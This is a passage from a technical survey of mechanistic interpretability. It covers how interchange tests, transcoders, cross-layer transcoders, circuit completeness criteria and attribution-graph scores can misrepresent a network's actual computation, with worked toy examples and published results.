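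For example, suppose a network receives two yes-or-no inputs, p and q, stores them as the number h = 2p + q, and outputs 1 if h is at least 2. Its output always equals p. Someone proposes a more complicated program that first computes r, which is 1 if p and q differ, and then outputs 1 if r and q differ. The proposed translation reads r and q from h as follows.

| h | r | q | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
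| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To test r, the experimenter keeps q = 0 from a base input with h = 0 and takes r = 1 from a source input with h = 1. In the table, this combination corresponds to h = 2, for which the network outputs 1. The program also outputs 1, because r and q differ. The outputs match for every pair, so the program scores 100 per cent, even though the comparison of p with q happens in the translation and not in the network. Testing on new pairs would not reveal this problem, because the translation is correct for every value of h.

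Allowing only linear translations rules out this example, since r goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0 as h increases, and no multiple of h does that. Most researchers allow only linear translations, on the hypothesis that networks store features as directions. But this restriction can cause them to miss real structure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention work by Csordás and colleagues on "onion" representations, in which a feature depends on the magnitude of an activation. Sutter and colleagues call the choice a dilemma because, without the restriction, there is no principled way to decide when a gain in accuracy justifies a more complex translation.

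Some interchange tests can still be informative despite this result. In the year example, the experimenter copies a neuron's own activation, so there is no translation to adjust. The risk of an uninformative test grows as the search is allowed more kinds of translation. Researchers whose explanation relies on a trained translation should therefore state what kinds the search allowed and report how well the same search does on a network with random weights.

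### What a pass supports

Passing the test supports the claimed role only for the task and kind of input tested. Suppose that swapping a group of neurons changes the 3.2 in "2 miles (3.2" to the right number of kilometres for the source sentence on nearly every pair, while swapping the same number of random neurons does not. This supports the claim that the model converts the number those neurons carry in sentences of this form, but not yet the claim that it uses them to compare two years. Huang and colleagues set two tasks per concept because neurons with the same description might detect a number in one layer and compare two numbers in another.

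The claim is also about the group as a whole. If the experimenter swapped 500 neurons together, the result does not show that any particular neuron plays the role, and some may contribute nothing. The test also does not show how later layers turn miles into kilometres, because it treats everything between the swapped neurons and the answer as a single step.

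## Whether a substitute computes in the same way as the network

To learn the steps between a unit and the answer, researchers have to follow the calculation through the MLP layers. This is hard with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because, as Dunefsky and colleagues point out, a typical SAE feature mixes very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the whole layer with features that pass simple weighted sums to one another. But the researchers are then following the transcoder's steps, which may differ from the network's, so the transcoder also has to be mechanistically faithful.

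Whether a substitute computes in the same way as the network is a less pressing question for an SAE, which only describes what a layer's activations contain. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that SAE features that are understandable and explain the activations may make the computation awkward to follow, but will not mislead anyone about what the activations contain. Explaining a layer with a transcoder involves a stronger claim, about how the layer turns its input into its output. A transcoder can reproduce the layer's outputs on text like its training data by a different method, much as two sorting algorithms put a list in the same order by different steps, and that method can give different outputs from the layer's on other text.

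Olah thinks the substitute's computation can differ only so much from the network's, because each transcoder has to predict its layer's true output after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, if two sorting algorithms had to have the same memory contents after every operation, they would probably be the same algorithm. But a transcoder can still compute somewhat differently from the network within a single layer.

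### A transcoder that memorises one input

Olah's example is the absolute value function, which a network can compute with two neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −3, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 3. The network applies this function to each coordinate of a vector, so a faithful transcoder needs two features per coordinate. Olah trained transcoders on random vectors whose coordinates were each either 0 or a number between −1 and 1. The transcoders learned almost exactly these features.

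Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5 per cent of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which adds

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are learned constants. This feature is active on p and writes p. The network treats p like any other vector, so it has no such part. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three coordinates also changed, and were no longer active on p.

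The sparsity penalty favours memorisation because a faithful transcoder needs three active features on p, while one that has memorised p needs only one. Memorisation requires both the repetition and the penalty, and Olah found that its extent depended on the product of the two. If the network itself had memorised p, the extra feature would be correct.

A version with three coordinates and no negative inputs shows the drawback. Suppose the memorising transcoder has the feature ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which writes (1, 1, 1). It also has one feature for each coordinate, such as ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which writes (1, 0, 0).

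| Input | True output | Memorising transcoder's output | Active features, faithful | Active features, memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 |

If inputs like the last one are rare, the average error is small and explained variance is high.

Something similar happens in the small language model with sparse MLPs that Korznikov and colleagues built. Their transcoder had enough features to copy the layer, and its normalised error was only 0.01. But its output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, so about half of a typical vector's squared length lay in other directions.

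### Comparing Jacobians

The memorising transcoder gives the right output on p, but for the wrong reason. One can see this by changing the input slightly. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of the effects of small changes, with entries

J_ij = ∂y_i/∂x_j

where J_ij is the rate at which output i changes with input j. In the three-coordinate version, the network's Jacobian at p has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because each output depends only on its own input. All three rows of the memorising transcoder's Jacobian are (1, 1, 1). If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the network's output becomes (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder's becomes (1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

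The Jacobian also avoids some of the ambiguity of raw weights. For a ReLU layer, it is a sum with one term per active neuron, and each term multiplies the neuron's output weights by its input weights. Reordering or rescaling the neurons therefore doesn't change it.

Olah therefore tried adding a penalty to the transcoder's training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. At p it equals 6, because six entries differ by 1. For a layer of Gemma 3 4B, whose inputs and outputs have 2,560 coordinates, each table would have over 6.5 million entries per token. A penalty that takes less computation is ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖², where v is a random vector, because it requires only the effect of moving the input in one direction. If the entries of v are 1 or −1 at random, this penalty at p is 12 when all three signs agree (a quarter of the time) and 4 otherwise,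 so it also averages 6.

In the toy experiment, the penalty removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three repeated coordinates remained slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and names two limits:

- A transcoder can cheat with features that have large weights and very negative biases. They are barely active, so a penalty on the size of activations hardly touches them, but they still supply the slopes that the Jacobian penalty asks for. A sparsity penalty that comes closer to counting active features makes this harder.
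- A perfect match may be undesirable if the network stores features in superposition. When ten neurons share the work of representing one feature, the Jacobian contains one strong response for that feature and nine weak ones for other things those neurons represent. Olah would not want the transcoder to reproduce the weak ones.

A third limit is that the Jacobian depends only on the function from input to output, so comparing Jacobians cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function by different steps. The two conjunction networks from earlier, for example, have the same Jacobian as long as x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. Matching Jacobians worked in Olah's example because a single nonlinear step leaves few ways to compute the same function. A calculation that runs over several layers leaves many more.

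### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described the design in 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread. It is meant to shorten explanations in which the same feature recurs across layers. With ordinary transcoders, one per layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in layer 1.

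Ameisen and colleagues warned that this gives the substitute a different causal structure from the network's. On the same prompt, the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, which the cross-layer version cannot show.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested the risk on a network whose steps they knew because they had written the weights themselves. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and a XOR b is true when exactly one of a and b is true. The first layer has four neurons:

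e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If they are the other way round, f is 1, and if they are equal, both e and f are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron,

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only if both XORs are true.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly but never activated a feature in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four each activated on one of the input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each activated when one of the XORs was false, and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

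Changing e shows how the cross-layer transcoder differs from the network. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are 1, so i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Setting e to 0 in the network reduces i to 0. The cross-layer transcoder represents i as coming straight from the inputs, so changing e should not affect i. An ordinary transcoder for the second layer also gave perfect outputs, but it read e, f, g and h as the network does.

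The analogy with sorting therefore does not apply to cross-layer transcoders. This transcoder matched the network's values after every layer but still skipped a step, because its features could write the second layer's output without reading the first layer's output.

The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. A lookup table may need many features, but features that are inactive on an input add nothing to the penalty for that input. Once an early feature is active, having it also write to later layers adds little or nothing. It adds nothing in designs that limit only the number of active features. In other designs, the penalty depends on the length of the feature's output vectors concatenated into one vector. Ten separate features that each write a vector of length 1 add about 10 units to the penalty, but one feature that writes all ten vectors adds about √10, or 3.2.

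Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each layer's vector separately, which would eliminate the penalty reduction. They have not tested this, but a reader who tried it on Qwen3 models reported little change in how the active features were spread across layers.

The Boolean task is unusually easy to solve with a lookup table, because two XORs joined by AND are true for only 4 input combinations. Thirty XORs joined by AND would be true for over a billion, so a larger task may force the transcoder to represent the intermediate steps.

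### Signs of the same shortcut in GPT-2 and Gemma

If cross-layer transcoders take shortcuts in language models, their active features should be concentrated in early layers. Lange and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small, where the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. Ordinary transcoders trained jointly on the same data had similar numbers in every layer.

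When feature contributions to Gemma-2-2B's top prediction were traced, nearly all of those in the cross-layer transcoder came from the first two layers, while those in the ordinary transcoders accumulated steadily with depth. However, the transcoders were public ones from different developers, so differences in training may account for part of the contrast.

The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same behaviour. The MIT licence, which accompanies much free software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma-2-2B correctly predicts "sell". The ordinary transcoders suggest that two groups of features combine to produce this prediction. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs by promoting another. The cross-layer transcoder has no counterpart to the second group, and its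 graph suggests that the model has memorised the text.

Some evidence supports the verb features, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This shows that the model's output can depend on those directions, and it is hard to reconcile with pure memorisation. But nobody knows what steps the model actually takes here, and Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer transcoder could be right.

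### Whether skipped steps matter if the outputs are right

One reader objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and suggested running the Boolean network and its substitute on inputs other than 1 and −1, where their outputs would probably differ. Lange and colleagues welcomed the test but did not accept it as a definition of unfaithfulness. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. A description of how one multiplies would be false of the other, even though their outputs would always match.

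The objection seems right for someone who only wants to forecast outputs. But an explanation of a network can also be used to predict what will happen when someone edits an activation. Even on the 16 inputs where the Boolean substitute's outputs are perfect, it gives the wrong prediction for setting e to 0. Faithfulness therefore matters in practice even on familiar inputs.

One way to test a substitute for a language model is to make the same change in both and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this for cross-layer transcoders. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects. They also estimated how much one feature influences another, and these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with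 the results of ablation in the original model. The transcoder is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but anyone who relies on a particular path should test it in the network.

Matching outputs on a single prompt are much weaker evidence. When analysing a prompt, researchers usually copy the network's attention patterns into the replacement model and correct for its error at each layer, which guarantees that the outputs match exactly. Barez and colleagues report that without these steps, a cross-layer replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

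### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the parts of a transcoder that agree with the network. They focused on what they call neuron features, which closely match a single neuron. To qualify, a feature usually needs a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with both the neuron's effective encoder and its output weights.

They measure agreement by treating each Jacobian as one long list of numbers and taking the cosine similarity between the two lists. They took this measure from *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues. For the memorising transcoder at p, the similarity would be 3/(√3 × 3), or about 0.58.

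For a transcoder on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same similarity, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Keeping only the most active neurons on each token matched or beat the full transcoder across the late layers. That method also came close to the best result possible for any table of the same complexity, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the transcoder's low score.

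Part of this result follows from the definition, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons and a feature that copies a neuron must resemble one of those contributions. The low figure for the other features is more informative, since a feature that captured a real combination of neurons should also have improved the match.

Neuron features also tend to recur when training starts from different random values. The table shows results for transcoders on the same layer, which has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if positive and negative activations are counted separately. These transcoders keep the 64 largest activations on each token.

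| Features in the transcoder | Recur in a second run | Match a neuron | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring features. Many features that did not match a neuron also stayed near their random starting directions. Their median cosine similarity to those directions was 0.48, compared with almost 0 for features that matched a neuron. A substitute can evidently reconstruct activations well even when many of its directions are largely arbitrary, as with partly random SAEs.

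However, the link between recurrence and neurons depends on the transcoder's design. In a transcoder with 262,000 features that used learned thresholds (JumpReLU), 67,000 features recurred but only 13,000 matched a neuron. At least 80 per cent of the recurring features therefore did not match a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not know what they are. The Gemma transcoders with poor Jacobian agreement also use JumpReLU, so recurrence may not indicate faithfulness.

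Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski later used this task to test neuron features and found matching features in public transcoders. Removing the contributions of these features lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. No other features that wrote to the same directions had a strong effect.

They also examined two public cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. This result fits the account of shortcuts, but they regard the result as preliminary.

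### Better predictions from a worse reconstruction

If the most active neurons already capture most of what a layer does, a transcoder may be unnecessary. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP, setting the others to zero, and passing the layer's output through a trained linear map, ŷ = Wy + b. They then measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the original model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical.

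Without the linear map, this replacement's squared error on Gemma 3 4B was larger than the variance of the activations. With the map, its KL divergence was lower than the transcoders', although it reconstructed the activations much less accurately than they did. Adding more trained terms improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

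The comparison favours the neurons because the researchers trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence, the measure on which it then scored better. The map also contains millions of weights that nobody has interpreted. Matching the original's probabilities shows only behavioural faithfulness. The result is therefore better evidence that good reconstruction and good prediction don't always go together than that the neuron version is more faithful.

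Arora and colleagues made a stronger case for neurons by leaving the network unchanged. To find a circuit, they estimated each neuron's contribution using a version of the model with the nonlinear parts fixed at their values for the current input. They then tested the selected neurons in the original model, setting all other neurons to their average activations. On subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, and this circuit was as sparse as those built from SAE features.

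They also repeated Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder study of questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they traced 257 neurons for this question and picked out 23 whose descriptions were especially meaningful. The 23 fell into the same groups as in Anthropic's study, including groups for Texas, for capitals and for saying "Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

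These are the network's own neurons, so they certainly exist in it. The labels and groups are less certain, because the researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand, and scaling one group (the "state" neurons) did not change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but they selected neurons only by how active they were. Arora and colleagues point out that the earlier work left out the obvious comparison of applying the same tracing method to neurons.

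### What transcoders still do better

Transcoders are better than neurons at isolating specific patterns such as word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common pairs, including "social security" and "public health", and for each pair chose the unit in the first six layers that best detected it. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated the unit contained the pair. It did in 75.6 per cent of cases for a public transcoder on Gemma 3 4B, and in none for neurons. Groups of eight neurons could detect the pairs almost as well as groups of eight transcoder features, so the neurons contained the information, but no single neuron was dedicated to a pair.

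The training method also matters. Two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B detected the pairs about equally well, but the text that most activated the chosen feature contained the pair in 21.7 per cent of cases for one transcoder and 2.6 per cent for the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original models represent such features.

Gemma 3 4B seems to use a combination of neurons when it translates the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 are active on the word, but none of them represents only red. One, for example, also responds to "transparent". In some transcoders, a feature combines two to four neurons and responds much more specifically to red. Ablation showed that two of the three neurons together help the model predict "red", so in this case the transcoder's feature describes a joint effect that separate descriptions of the neurons would miss.

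## Measuring what the explanation leaves out

An explanation can be right about every component it names and still omit others that serve the same function. In the earlier network with two redundant units, a and b, either unit is enough to keep the output at 1. A circuit containing only unit a reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. But removing unit a from both leaves the network's output at 1 while the circuit's falls to 0.

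### Completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), turned this check into a criterion called completeness. Let M be the whole network, C the circuit and F the average performance on a task. For any set K of the circuit's components, C∖K is the circuit without K and M∖K is the network without K. The incompleteness score,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small for every choice of K. For the circuit containing only a, the score is 0 when K is empty but 1 when K contains a.

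The whole network always passes this test, so a second criterion, minimality, excludes idle components. A component v belongs in the circuit if, for some set K, removing v as well as K makes a large difference:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

In the circuit containing both units, b passes because removing it after removing a lowers the output from 1 to 0. Removing b alone doesn't change the output, so b would look unnecessary without K.

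Wang and colleagues applied both criteria to the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to identify who received the milk in the sentence about Mary and John. They measured performance by the average lead, in logits, of the right name over the wrong one, which is 3.56 in the whole network. Their circuit came within 0.46 of that lead, so it achieved 87 per cent of the network's performance. The circuit includes backup heads, which they discovered when removing all the main heads that copy the right name reduced the lead by only 5 per cent.

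Nobody can test every K, since a circuit of just 20 components has over a million subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore tried random sets, then whole classes of heads with the same role, and all the incompleteness scores were small. Finally, they built sets one head at a time to maximise the score, and found scores of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the network's original lead. The sets found this way mixed heads with different roles and usually made no obvious sense.

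A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's score, matched the network's lead to within about 0.1, slightly closer than the fuller circuit. But tests on random sets and whole classes of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete. Choosing between the two by performance alone would therefore have favoured the circuit that leaves more out. The fuller circuit did better on those tests, but the step-by-step search gave similarly large incompleteness scores for both, so the fuller circuit is not complete either.

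The experimenter's search method can also miss components. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three ways components combine, illustrated here with two units that each equal 1 in normal use.

| Combination | Output after removing one unit | Output after restoring one unit when both are off |
|---|---|---|
| AND, y = ReLU(a + b − 1) | Falls from 1 to 0 | Stays at 0 |
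| OR, y = s − ReLU(s − 1), with s = a + b | Stays at 1 | Rises from 0 to 1 |
| ADDER, y = (a + b)/2 | Falls from 1 to ½ | Rises from 0 to ½ |

A search has to include both removing units one at a time and restoring them one at a time. Removal alone misses an OR pair, where either unit is enough to produce the effect, and restoration alone misses an AND pair, where both units are required. In language models, OR combinations typically link backup paths.

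### How the score depends on the experiment

The 87 per cent figure comes from one way of running the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the same circuit and varied how they tested it.

| Change to the experiment | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate the connections outside the circuit instead of the components | Much higher |
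| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore which token positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Miller and colleagues think that ablating connections at the specified positions best represents the original hypothesis, but doing so gave a median score well over 100 per cent. A circuit with such a score favours the right name by a larger margin than the full network does, so it evidently leaves out something that reduces the network's preference for that name.

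The last row depends on how the percentages are averaged. If the network's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1, dividing the circuit's total lead by the network's gives 4/4.5, or 89 per cent. Averaging the separate percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 per cent. A prompt on which the network's lead is close to zero can produce an enormous percentage, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, so a circuit that matches the network on average may match it on few individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

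They also showed that the experiment partly determines which circuit is correct. Their example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head receives each character's position through a connection that carries the same values on every input. Setting this connection to zero destroys the position information, so the circuit has to include it, but the circuit can omit it if the experiment substitutes values from another input, because that changes nothing. Three automatic search methods had appeared to fail on this network, but only because they substituted values from other inputs while the list of correct connections assumed zeros. When Miller and colleagues made the two consistent, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

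For the sentences about Mary and John, a circuit tested with zero ablation likewise has to include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name at all. Mean ablation leaves that tendency in place, so the circuit only has to explain how GPT-2 picks the right name. Any claim that a circuit is complete therefore has to include the replacement value and the prompts.

Search methods can be judged on networks with known circuits. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers trained for this purpose. Training rewarded each network when swapping the value of a circuit component had the effect predicted by a known program, and penalised it when swapping any other component changed the output. Without the penalty, components outside the supposed circuit could still affect the answer. In tests on 16 of the networks, a method that removes connections one by one clearly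 beat one that learns which components to keep, whereas earlier examples had given inconclusive results. Components outside these circuits can still contribute a constant amount, so the known circuits are complete only for what varies between inputs.

More recent work also looks beyond a single average. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), an entry to a competition on finding circuits, reports that the estimated importance of a connection varies between prompts for the same task and sometimes changes sign. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes statistical tests that avoid searching through subsets of the circuit.

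### Circuits pruned from weight-sparse transformers

Circuits would be easier to find if networks had fewer connections. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which almost all of the weights are zero. They then pruned the network for each of several narrow tasks, fixing as many components as possible at their average values while keeping the loss low. The remaining circuits were smaller than those from ordinary networks with the same loss, and people could understand how they worked.

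A researcher outside OpenAI who replicated the work also obtained small, readable circuits, but found several ways they differed from the original networks. One test used a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few for something the network had no reason to learn.

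Some nodes also played different roles in the circuits than in the original network. In one circuit, a node's activation distinguished questions from statements, which it did not do in the original network. In another, an attention head that normally attends back to the name spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence. The circuit still worked because the only remaining nodes feeding into the head were active on names and almost inactive elsewhere.

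The clearest failure came from sentences with two names, in which the network had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both people had the same gender, the original network was right on 81 per cent of sentences, but many pruned circuits were right on almost none.

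These results are evidence against the pruning method, but not against training with sparse weights. They may also overstate the problem for OpenAI's version, because the replication replaced removed components with zeros. Replacing them with their average values might have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 nodes even for choosing a pronoun.

Pruning is prone to removing components whose effects happen to cancel, because it searches a huge number of subsets for one that gives the right answer. A tougher test removes random subsets of the components outside the circuit, or subsets chosen to make failure likely, and requires the network to still perform the task each time. If those components are irrelevant, it should not matter which of them are missing.

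### Error terms in attribution graphs

Explanations built from learned features have a remainder that one can calculate. If y is the true output of an MLP on some token and ŷ is the transcoder's approximation, the error term is

e = y − ŷ

Adding e back makes the substitute's output exact on that prompt, but nobody has explained e. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) tracks e in attribution graphs, which show how tokens and features contribute to the output on one prompt. Each error term is a node that affects later nodes but has no inputs.

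To score a graph, they take the absolute size of every direct effect and scale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. This gives a table A, in which A_ts is the share of node t's input that comes from node s. The influence of one node on another along all paths is then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output y that can be traced all the way back to the tokens of the prompt:

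replacement = Σ B_y,token

The rest begins at error nodes. The completeness score instead looks at each node's immediate inputs:

completeness = Σ_t v_t(1 − ε_t) / Σ_t v_t

Here t runs over the features and the output, ε_t is the share of t's input that comes from error nodes, and v_t is t's influence on the output (1 for the output itself).

Suppose the output gets 0.8 of its input from one feature and 0.2 from an error node, and the feature gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.67. It is higher because it counts all of the output's input from the feature as explained, even though half of the feature's own input is unexplained.

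On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary transcoders of the same total size scored 0.78 and 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports that cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B typically score about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement, and explain 70 to 80 per cent of the variance. The models and prompts are different, so the higher scores do not necessarily mean that the method has improved. Draye and colleagues also tried training for the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable.

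Path length probably explains much of the gap in replacement score between the two kinds of transcoder. If every node gets a share c of its input from non-error nodes, a path of n steps retains about cⁿ. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary ones. Raising the completeness scores to these powers gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step the network takes would also score higher this way, so a high replacement score is not evidence of mechanistic faithfulness.

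The full graphs are too large to read, so researchers prune them and count the removed nodes as errors. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give these figures:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a similar cut-off, keeping the nodes that supply 80 per cent of the influence and the edges that supply 98 per cent. The simplified diagrams in publications usually show far less than the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their diagrams because they had left out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate the prompt is a maths problem. Readers should therefore check whether a quoted score is for the diagram or the larger graph.

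An average score can hide a prompt on which the method fails. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused when Ameisen and colleagues gave it a request for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal.

The scores also don't count some omissions at all. The graphs take the network's attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model's prediction of "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". Neuronpedia now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include learned attention components, which address this gap.

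Inactive features are missing too, although their inactivity may be what matters. Recognising a familiar name suppresses Haiku's "can't answer" features, so an ordinary graph of a confident answer would not include them. Finally, a feature counts as explained even if its label is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was for sums that end in 5, because of the text that followed its activations.

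### The remainder of a single unit

Descriptions of a unit usually focus on its strongest activations, so it helps to calculate how much of its activity they omit. Suppose that in 1,000 tokens a neuron takes the value 10 on one legal term, 1 on 50 assorted tokens, −2 on 20 others and 0 on the rest. The absolute activations add up to 10 + 50 + 40 = 100, so "legal terms" covers 10 per cent of the neuron's activity. Measured by squared activations, which give more weight to large values, it covers 100 out of 230, or 43 per cent. If the neuron's effect is proportional to its activation, the lower figure better reflects how much of that effect the description covers.

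The transcoder features that copy neurons in Gemma 3 4B show how much an explanation can leave out. In one layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that such a feature was typically active about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same texts. Each feature also covers only one sign of the neuron's activation. Even an accurate explanation of the feature therefore leaves out most of the cases where the neuron is active. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a neuron's broader activity as several coherent clusters, which suggests listing the secondary meanings separately, each with its sign and its share of the total.

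Someone who understands every feature in a layer may still be unable to say in a few words what one of its neurons does. A sparse autoencoder trained on the activations inside an MLP reconstructs each neuron's activation by adding up contributions from the features. If most features contribute to most neurons, a single neuron's activation is a long sum of unrelated terms.

Whether this is a gap depends on the question being asked. The rest of the network receives only the layer's combined output, not the neuron's separate activation. If the features account for that output, an explanation of the layer can ignore how individual neurons contribute to it. But an explanation of the neuron itself is then incomplete, and a researcher who plans to edit the neuron needs to know every feature the edit would disturb.

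### Proofs and very small networks

Anyone who uses an explanation in a mathematical proof must deal with whatever the explanation leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies small transformers that had learned to output the largest number in a list. It uses explanations of these transformers to prove that the models' accuracy could not fall below a certain level.

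One can always prove such a result by running the network on every possible input, which takes no understanding. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, that means 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. A shorter proof has to use the structure of the weights, for example by showing that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. They also found that more faithful explanations led to tighter guarantees.

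The difficulty comes from what the explanation omits. Suppose an explanation shows that the right answer leads by 5 logits, but leaves out 100 terms that could each shift the lead by 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random, they typically shift the lead by about 1 in total, and the right answer stays ahead. A proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a shift of 10, so it cannot guarantee the right answer. Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of such errors, which have no apparent structure, as a main obstacle to extending the method.

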